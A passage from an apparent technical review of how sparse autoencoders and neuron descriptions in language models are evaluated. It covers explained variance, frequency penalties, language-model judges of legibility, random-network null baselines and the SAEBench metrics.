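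Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter constraint. The other designs can use more latents on some inputs than on others, which leaves more room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause. The constraint also doesn't quite match their data, in which the number of active features varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 4.5. TopK did best even though it uses exactly 20 latents on every input.

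The realistic rates, which imitate the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs, give the clearest evidence against explained variance. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. A researcher who saw only explained variance and L0 would have no reason to prefer TopK.

The features that the SAEs did find were almost all among the most common. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity. The rarest half account for about 0.7%, so an SAE could miss every one of them with almost no effect on its reconstruction error. If a dangerous behaviour is rare in the training text, the feature for it would be among those that the training objective rewards least.

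The experiment is limited as evidence about language models. Its features are independent and have random directions, whereas a real model's features have hierarchies and correlations. It also has more active features relative to its dimensions, at 20% of the number of dimensions. In the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B and compared with partly random versions, L0 was between about 3% and 14% of the number of dimensions. Easier data might allow better recovery. Even so, the result shows that an SAE can produce a sparse reconstruction this good without finding the true features.

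### Latents that are active all the time

L0 equals the sum of the latents' firing rates. A latent that is active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to it, as much as 50 latents that are each active on 1%. An SAE with 1,000 latents has an L0 of about 10 if every latent is active on 1% of tokens, or if five are active on every token and the other 995 on about 0.5%. A penalty on L0 is the same in both cases, so if a constantly active latent reduces the reconstruction error enough, training will keep it.

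Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described this problem in 2025. Both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs contained latents that fired on a large share of tokens, and these often seemed uninterpretable. Their remedy was to add a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. One way to write this *quadratic-frequency penalty* is

$$\lambda \sum_i \left( f_i + \frac{f_i^2}{f_0} \right)$$

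where $f_i$ is the firing rate of latent $i$ and $f_0$ is a scale that the researcher picks. The first term is the usual L0 penalty. The second is negligible for latents with rates far below $f_0$ and dominates for those far above it. With $f_0 = 0.1$ and leaving out $\lambda$, one latent that is active on half of all tokens now costs 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, while 50 latents that are each active on 1% cost 0.55 in total.

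Smith and colleagues used this penalty to train SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents and left the other firing rates almost unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK. When they weighted each latent's legibility score by how often it fired, the new SAEs tended to do better than standard JumpReLU ones. McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of the idea for Gemma Scope 2 and eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team also used a form of Matryoshka training, which other researchers had found to reduce absorption.

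It is less clear whether these latents should be removed. A commenter on the work by Smith and colleagues objected that they might represent something the model computes on almost every token, in which case removing them would improve the scores but make the SAE less faithful. Smith and colleagues had already raised this possibility. They also suspected that the penalty might just split one frequent latent into several rarer ones that were equally hard to interpret. They had not tested the new SAEs on downstream tasks. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is compatible with splitting, because most of what the frequent latents contributed must still be somewhere in the SAE.

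Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether frequent latents come from the model or from the training procedure. They found the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens in an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and removed the directions these latents span from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had almost no frequent latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, the frequent ones came back. If frequent latents were just a by-product of training, they should have reappeared in both cases.

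Many of the frequent latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. As in the copying SAE, one latent of each pair covers the positive values of a quantity and the other covers the negative values. Sun and colleagues could also interpret some of these latents. Several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others raise or lower the probability of every next token that starts with a particular letter, and one pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. It makes sense for a model to track such properties all the time, since the length of a sentence so far, for instance, helps predict a full stop.

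They explained fewer than half of the frequent latents, and they suspect some of the rest are noisy combinations of rare features. Even the real signals may not correspond to single latents, because latents that are nearly always active together can span the right directions without any one of them matching a feature. So a penalty on firing rate may well remove some bad latents. But if a model represents position in the sentence on every token, an SAE in which no latent fires on more than 10% of tokens has to split that feature across several latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

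## Legibility ratings: what human and language-model judges score

None of the easily computed metrics shows whether anyone can tell what a latent stands for. Researchers first judged this by reading the passages on which a latent was most active and rating how well a single idea accounted for them. Large SAEs have far too many latents for people to do this, so researchers now use language models for both the reading and the rating.

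### How a language model scores a latent

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure for neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), and SAE researchers adopted it. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where the latent is active and how strongly.
2. Show a language model some of these passages, usually including the strongest, and have it write a short description of what activates the latent.
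3. Give a judge, also a language model, the description and a set of test passages without their activations, and have it predict the activations.
4. Compare the predictions with the true activations.

Bills and colleagues used *simulation*, in which the judge predicts the activation at every token and the score is the correlation with the true values. This takes a lot of compute and a capable judge. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo and colleagues used two tests that need less compute. In *detection*, the judge only decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.

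Suppose a latent has the description "mentions of dogs", and the judge gets ten test sentences:

| Test sentence | Latent's strongest activation | Judge's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barked at the postman. | 10 | 10 |
| Her puppy chewed a slipper. | 8 | 10 |
| Two greyhounds raced along the beach. | 6 | 10 |
| He whistled and the terrier came back. | 4 | 10 |
| The vet had a long queue this morning. | 2 | 0 |
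| Interest rates rose again in May. | 0 | 0 |
| The train to Leeds was late. | 0 | 0 |
| She poured the tea. | 0 | 0 |
| The committee meets on Tuesday. | 0 | 0 |
| Rain is likely in the north. | 0 | 0 |

For detection, the judge answers yes to the first four sentences, so it correctly classifies four of the five that activate the latent and all five that do not. The usual score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of these two rates, which is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9 here and 0.5 for guessing. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.91. Smith and colleagues scored latents similarly, with one prediction per passage, but used rank correlation, which ignores the exact sizes of the activations.

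### High scores without the description

A score of 0.9 is impressive only if a judge needs the description to get it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that judges in several public pipelines don't need it. For example, Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for an SAE on GPT-2 small. The passages that activate a latent are 17 tokens long and centred on its strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. In passages that don't activate the latent, the marks are elsewhere. For 500 random latents, the rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked", which ignores the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

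Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code that was probably in use. If the marks in silent passages were instead spread at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the judges. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

Simulation has a similar problem. OpenAI's 2023 data lists first the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly. Across 400 neurons, predicting activity on those five passages and none elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's published predictions reached 0.160. GPT-4 could not have exploited the order because it did not have access to it, but the comparison shows that a correlation of 0.160 demonstrates little on this data.

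It is less clear that the judges take these shortcuts. The ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 fuzzing items for each judge, and the judges mostly got those right. But their accuracy rose with that of the counting rule, so Chen leaves open whether they use the number of marks. Chen also rescored 49 latents on passages cut at random points, using a commercial model as the judge. The average correlation fell from 0.478 to 0.331, though the new passages were also longer and included a different mix of text. The latents' ranking stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. When the descriptions were shuffled among latents, the average correlation was 0.013, so this judge does use the descriptions.

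So a published absolute score means little unless it is compared with the score of the best rule that ignores the description. Rankings seem more reliable, although evidence from one judge and 49 latents cannot rule out that some would change. Even when a judge relies entirely on the description, its scores may not measure anything the model learned, because SAEs trained on networks with random weights also get good legibility scores.

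### Scoring without a description

A low score can come from an incoherent latent or from a poor description of a coherent one. If the first model had described the same latent as "mentions of pets", the judge would have wrongly predicted activity on sentences about cats. Some latents may also be easy to recognise but hard to put into words.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by dropping the description. In their *intruder* test, the judge gets five short passages. Four activate the latent to a similar degree, the fifth does not activate it, and the judge has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

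They tried this on 56 latents from SAEs for a small language model with 135 million parameters. Human raters found the intruder 65% of the time. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the latents, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tended to score somewhat lower than the humans, but it largely agreed with them about which latents were legible:

| Automatic score | Correlation with human intruder scores |
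|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity of passages according to a small embedding model | 0.48 |

The comparison favours the intruder test because the human scores come from the same test. The human raters were Paulo and Belrose, who know what latents tend to look like. Two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 latents, with only three to five questions each. Still, a correlation of 0.50 means detection scores account for only a quarter of the variation in how well people recognised a latent's pattern.

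The intruder test highlights the tokens that activate the latent in four passages, and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. A judge might therefore sometimes spot the intruder because its highlights look arbitrary. This would matter most for latents that respond to a type of word rather than a topic.

### What a high score leaves out

All ten sentences in the table could come from a latent that misses half of all sentences mentioning dogs. Suppose dogs appear in 1% of sentences and the latent is active on half of those. About 0.5% of the sentences on which it is inactive then mention a dog. A random sample of five inactive sentences has only about a 2.5% chance of including one, so the latent will usually score as well as one that detects every dog. Absorption produces latents of this kind, such as the "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "short".

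A harder test uses passages that resemble the active ones but don't activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gave people a description and two similar texts and asked them to choose the one that activated the latent. If both texts mention dogs, the description "mentions of dogs" doesn't help them choose. This failure would not show whether the latent fails to activate on some mentions of dogs or responds to something narrower that the description should have named.

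Judges are also less accurate on weak activations. Without the sentence about the vet, the dog latent would have had a perfect detection score. Paulo and Belrose split each latent's activations into ten bands by strength. Human accuracy was 78% in the strongest bands, compared with 65% on average. The language model's accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the weakest band than in the strongest. For the most legible latents, accuracy stayed above 75% in every band.

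In the next test, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different band of activation strength. If a latent only signalled that one concept was present, the bands would look alike and accuracy would be 20%. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weak passage among four strong ones 51% of the time, so the weak passages often lacked something that the strong ones shared. The latents do not seem to measure degrees of one concept either, because a strong passage among weak ones should then be just as easy to find, and accuracy on that task was only about 13%. A latent's description is least reliable in borderline cases, which matters to anyone who wants to use the latent as a detector.

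The standard score also does not measure what a latent or neuron does to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" in prompts on two unrelated topics, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

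A direct way to test whether descriptions capture what the model needs is to predict the latents' activations from the descriptions, replace the real values with the predictions, and let the model continue. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work and report mostly negative results. Passing this test takes much more than a good score on each latent, because small errors on single latents can add up when the model relies on many predictions at once.

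### Averaging over latents

Researchers usually compare whole SAEs by scoring a random sample of latents from each and taking the average. Smith and colleagues described a hypothetical SAE for which this average is badly misleading. Almost every latent detects a single *bigram*, a specific pair of adjacent tokens, and is easy to describe, but the few remaining latents reconstruct the entire activation and are illegible.

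Say there are 99,000 bigram latents with a score of 0.9 and 1,000 illegible latents with a score of 0.1. The average is 0.89. But if the illegible latents are active on every token, a typical token activates all 1,000 of them and about one bigram latent. Weighting each latent by how often it is active gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 1000 \times 0.1}{1001} \approx 0.10$$

which is a much better description of what a researcher would find on looking at any given token.

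The choice of weights also affected their comparison of real SAEs. With equal weights, the scores showed no clear pattern, though TopK and Gated SAEs did slightly better than JumpReLU ones. With frequency weights, scores fell as L0 rose for most designs, but the JumpReLU designs became more legible again at high L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for that rise. They recommend reporting both averages.

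Latents that are rarely active can still be important. A latent for attempts to deceive the user might be active on one token in a million, so it would barely affect a frequency-weighted average. The weighted score is useful for estimating how much of a typical activation is legible. But looking for a rare danger requires knowing whether one particular latent is legible and complete, which neither the weighted nor the unweighted average shows.

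### Explanations and human performance

Even a score that matches human ratings perfectly might not identify the explanations that help people. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this for AI systems that help people make decisions, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). Researchers commonly evaluated these systems' explanations by asking people to predict the AI's answer from them. Results on that task did not predict how well people did on the actual decisions, and neither did people's trust in the system or their preferences among explanations.

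Those explanations did not describe latents, but the legibility score closely resembles the prediction task, with a language model in place of the person. More recent work on SAEs has mostly checked the score against human perception. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapted the score to vision models by using image captions, and found in a user study that it captured people's perception of explanation quality. Standard SAE metrics did not correlate with this score or with one another, which is evidence against inferring legibility from easily computed metrics, at least for vision. The human test in *SAEExplainer* does measure performance, but the task is predicting activations.

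*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a task that is closer to a real decision. The task is to judge whether a language model is toxic, given a prompt, the model's output, and descriptions of its one to five most important latents. Comparing decisions made with and without the descriptions shows what the descriptions contribute. However, another language model, Qwen3-14B, makes the decisions in place of a human analyst, and it might use the descriptions better or worse than a person would.

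### The claim that neurons are already legible

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed illegible. Cammarata disputes that premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata notes that in 2023, human raters gave the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model 0 out of 14, and the OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. In the newer model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

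These figures come from different models and standards. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Better descriptions probably also account for some of the change. One neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

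Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. They tested their neuron descriptions in three ways:

- A judge used a description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
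- They deleted a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- They used descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% comes from an easy comparison, because random text seldom contains the concept and so seldom shows what a neuron misses. The 73% is better evidence than an ordinary legibility score, because the predictions took the neuron's place inside the model. It covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues also found that these affect the model most.

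Their evidence for that is a pruning test in which they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero for each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. On the made-up scaling curve used earlier for loss recovered, a 2.9% increase from a loss of 2 is equivalent to cutting training compute by about 43%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert that is always active untouched. Counting its neurons, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A full account of one prediction could thus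 involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each is easy to describe. inneratom-ai also point to earlier work by the research group Transluce, which found that explanations of particular behaviours in terms of neurons can be both small and faithful.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerns the text on which researchers measure legibility. It argues that interpretability is meant to help with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on familiar text are not enough. The post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that a description should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

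The post contains no experiment, but a result from inneratom-ai supports its general point. Expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens in place of the router. Much of the apparent legibility therefore came from examining each neuron on a narrow selection of text. inneratom-ai have not yet checked this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router depends much less on what the token is.

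Shone and Dunlap's results favour Goodfire's side on one point. In the cases they sampled from open models, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also tried neurons on safety tasks. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

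## Random networks and random features that pass the same tests

A metric may give meaningless explanations scores as high as real ones. Researchers check for this with a *null baseline*, a deliberately uninformative version of the method, such as an SAE trained on a network with random weights. Suppose half of SAEs find a model's real features, and 90% of those score above 0.85 for legibility. If only 5% of the meaningless SAEs also score above 0.85, an SAE with such a score has a 95% chance of having found real features. If 80% of them do, the chance is only 53%.

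*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) brought this check to interpretability. It gave image classifiers random weights and tested whether this changed their saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier. Some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, were insensitive to the weights and so could not explain what the classifier had learned. But the result of such a test depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

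*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which a common analysis found activity in a dead salmon, frames the check as a hypothesis test. A researcher builds many null models, applies the same method to each, and counts how often a null model scores as well as the real one. Researchers can make null models by randomising some or all of the weights, rotating the activations at random, or shuffling the labels. Each change destroys different structure, so the choice of null model determines what a researcher can conclude when the real model scores better.

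### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the check on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

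- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Fully randomised:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it replaces.
- **Randomised except for embeddings:** as above, but the model keeps its trained *embeddings*, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input, and the matching weights at the output.
- **Untrained:** the model as it was before training began.
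- **Control:** the trained model, but with a fresh random vector for each token every time it appears, so a word never has the same vector twice.

They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing and reported the *AUROC*, the probability that the judge rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near 0.5. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions, and often far lower for the control.

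The control also helps to rule out that the judge relied on the shortcuts Chen found in public fuzzing data, such as counting the marked tokens. If the judge had, the control should have scored well too.

The randomised versions scored relatively low in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose legibility scores clearly separated trained from random weights in a one-layer model. But the largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the trend might not continue in much larger models.

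Heap and colleagues got similar results when they varied the width and sparsity of the SAEs and when they used ten times as much training data for two of the models. In one variation, for the model with 1 billion parameters, they trained very small SAEs, with only two latents per activation dimension and four active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse than the full-sized ones on explained variance and loss recovered, but their legibility scores were about the same.

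Loss recovered cannot be used to compare trained and random networks. A random network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE, so there is no useful performance to recover.

### How a random network produces legible latents

Text has structure, and a random network preserves much of it. Even when a token's vector is random, the token gets the same vector every time it appears, so later activations still carry information about which token it was.

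Multiplying by a random matrix does not destroy a sparse code either. Suppose the inputs to a layer are sums of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse and the columns of $D$ are the directions. The layer multiplies by a weight matrix $W$, and the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. For example, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ at strength 5 gives the activation $(3,4)$. An arbitrary matrix with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ turns this into $(2,7)$, which is 5 times $(0.4, 1.4)$. An SAE trained on the matrix's outputs can still describe this vector with one latent.

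A transformer also contains nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of a small random network with ReLU were easier to describe sparsely than its inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise with no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in the transformers.

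The sampled latents show that a latent can score well by detecting a single word. In an untrained model, one latent responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes, regardless of the word's meaning. In a model with randomised weights, another responded to "small". A judge can easily predict when such latents are active, because the description only has to name the word. By contrast, a latent from the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in names like "Economic Development Authority", and its description mentioned economic concepts and growth.

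Random networks may pass these tests unusually easily on language, because individual words are both rare and meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, is not tied to one token. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones.

To separate the trained from the randomised models, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, in the passages that activate it most, the *entropy* is

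$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to "dog", "puppy", "terrier" and "greyhound" has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In the trained models, average entropy rose from the early to the later layers. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

The control had consistently high entropy because its latents responded to many unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone does not indicate quality. The trained and randomised models differed most clearly when Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against legibility. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens were harder to describe. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. This is roughly what one would expect of a latent for a concept, though Heap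 and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and do not treat entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

### Partly random SAEs on a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues, whose SAEs missed most of the known features in artificial data, also built null baselines for real models. They kept the language model as it was and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three baselines alongside each ordinary SAE:

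- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** random projections of the activation determine when each latent is active, and the decoder learns the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** both parts learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the one or five latents most associated with a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

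| Metric | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary says that the baselines match trained SAEs, and lists scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for legibility, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The main text gives the baseline's legibility score as 0.88. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single baseline achieved all three. The soft-frozen decoder was worse at probing, especially with five latents, where it lost more than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The frozen decoder was much worse at editing.

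Picking the best baseline for each metric also favours the baselines when scores are noisy. Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that scores on this benchmark suite vary noticeably between repeated runs on the same SAE.

Small gaps may also be real. Korznikov and colleagues trained three SAEs of each type with different random seeds, and compared trained SAEs with baselines across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Three runs are too few to show that trained SAEs and baselines are equal where the difference was not significant. For instance, the probing gap of 0.03 in the table is compatible with a true gap between about −0.02 and 0.08.

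The soft-frozen decoder explains 78.5% of the variance and the trained SAE 85.2%, but the soft-frozen decoder's squared error is about 45% larger, because it leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained compared with the SAE's 14.8%.

The editing results for the other layers are weak evidence about SAEs, because the trained ones barely worked there. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, so it scores about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and about 0.53 in Llama 3 8B. One frozen decoder in Llama scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and its latents predicted concepts no better than guessing. Layer 12 of Gemma is the only place in these experiments where a baseline could have matched a trained SAE that clearly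 worked.

### How random the baselines are

A soft-frozen decoder can learn more than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37°. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction $r$ and the model has a true feature with direction $u$. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so $r$ and $u$ are nearly perpendicular. The constraint then permits

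$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the true feature, about 30 times the typical value for a random direction. In squared length, 36% of the latent's direction can be learned.

Korznikov and colleagues instead calculate that a given true direction has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the SAE's 73,728 starting directions. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder must get its scores by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out a latent that fully matches an arbitrary feature, but not the partial match described above, which might be enough for an edit to work, particularly if the random part of the direction has little effect on the model's output.

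Tightening the limit by raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the score for probing with one latent from 0.66 to 0.64. At 0.95, at most about 10% of each direction's squared length can be learned. With fully random directions, the editing score was only about 0.56, so a small learned component accounts for most of the difference between editing that works and editing that mostly doesn't. The decoder has to learn surprisingly little, but fully random features do not pass the editing test.

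The frozen decoder has a different weakness as a null baseline. Legibility and sparse probing depend only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and this baseline's encoder is trained freely on a real language model's activations. The baseline's good probing score is evidence that an SAE can have useful latents with meaningless directions, but not that the probing test rewards latents that are active at random. The meaningless directions matter to anyone who plans to steer a model with them.

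The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for probing and legibility. When probing with one latent, it kept about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, compared with 87% for the frozen decoder. About 30% of its latents had legibility scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90.

Still, 62% is high for random projections. Korznikov and colleagues point to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with a concept by chance. If a concept corresponds to one direction in 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions will have a similarity of about 0.09 with it, more than four times the typical value, and the probe will use that latent. Any report of the best latent's accuracy therefore needs a baseline with an equally large dictionary, however the SAE was trained.

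The results also depend on how the random directions are drawn. The frozen decoder in the table uses directions drawn with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to point where the model's activations vary most. When directions were drawn evenly instead, the score for probing with one latent fell from 0.69 to 0.67, significantly below the trained SAE. For JumpReLU SAEs at the same layer, however, evenly drawn directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. At layer 19, the best baseline for JumpReLU scored 0.74 and the trained SAE scored 0.81.

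### What follows for SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues had a reason to suspect that ordinary SAEs stay close to their random starts. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of the latents' directions had hardly moved. They call this *lazy training*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starts, had only 30% of their latents in common. The starting point therefore has a large influence, but the shared 30% cannot be left over from the random starts, because two unrelated starts would almost never produce the same direction in so many dimensions.

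Many published responses to the random-transformer experiment attributed the result to the scoring. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter argued that legibility scores were similar because single-token latents are the easiest to describe and random networks have plenty of them. The commenter did not expect an SAE trained on a random transformer to have, for example, a latent that tracks a token's position in the text. The thread also quotes Leo Gao, first author of the study on GPT-4's SAE, who attributed the result to problems in how researchers evaluate SAEs and would "strongly bet" that latents from random networks are much worse. The entropy results support his view of their quality, since only the trained models had legible latents that covered many tokens.

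Another commenter was unsurprised because they suspected that SAEs learn features of the data more than features of the model. The random-transformer experiment shows that this can happen. A better legibility score would not rule it out, because a latent could track a real and abstract pattern in the text that the model never uses. Evidence that a latent affects the model's output is harder to explain this way. Deleting Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent hurt the model's predictions, which would not happen if the pattern existed only in the data.

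Both groups ended up making claims mainly about metrics. Heap and colleagues first published their study under a title about SAEs interpreting random transformers, but the title of the version accepted at ICLR in 2026 is about the metrics. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues concluded in their conference abstract that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. In the abstract of their November 2026 version, they go further and suggest that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms, although in the discussion they call their findings a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

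The experiments on real models show that a network that has learned nothing can get a high average legibility score, and that latents with random directions can get a good probing score. Neither result shows that the latents of a fully trained SAE are wrong. The case for that rests more on the artificial data, where the true features are known.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the comparison with several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each metric separately. Their results also suggest using a random encoder as the baseline for metrics that depend on when latents are active, and fully random directions for metrics that depend on what latents do to the model.

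## SAEBench and the audit of its metrics

The probing and editing scores in those comparisons come from SAEBench, a suite of tests that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025. They wanted to know whether designs that reconstruct activations better at the same L0 are also better in other ways, so they trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited five of the eight metrics and a newer version of one, and advised researchers to stop using two.

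Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and target L0s from 20 to 640.

### What the metrics test

Three of the eight metrics are loss recovered, a legibility score based on detection, and the extended measure of absorption. A fourth, unlearning, tests whether suppressing a few latents can make a model fail questions about dangerous biology without getting worse at other subjects. The remaining four test how well latents match concepts that people have labelled.

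*Sparse probing* trains a classifier on the latents that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it. To find a latent for French text, for example, it averages each latent's activation over each text and picks the latent whose average differs most between French texts and others. SAEBench repeats this for 35 classification tasks from five datasets, with one, two or five latents.

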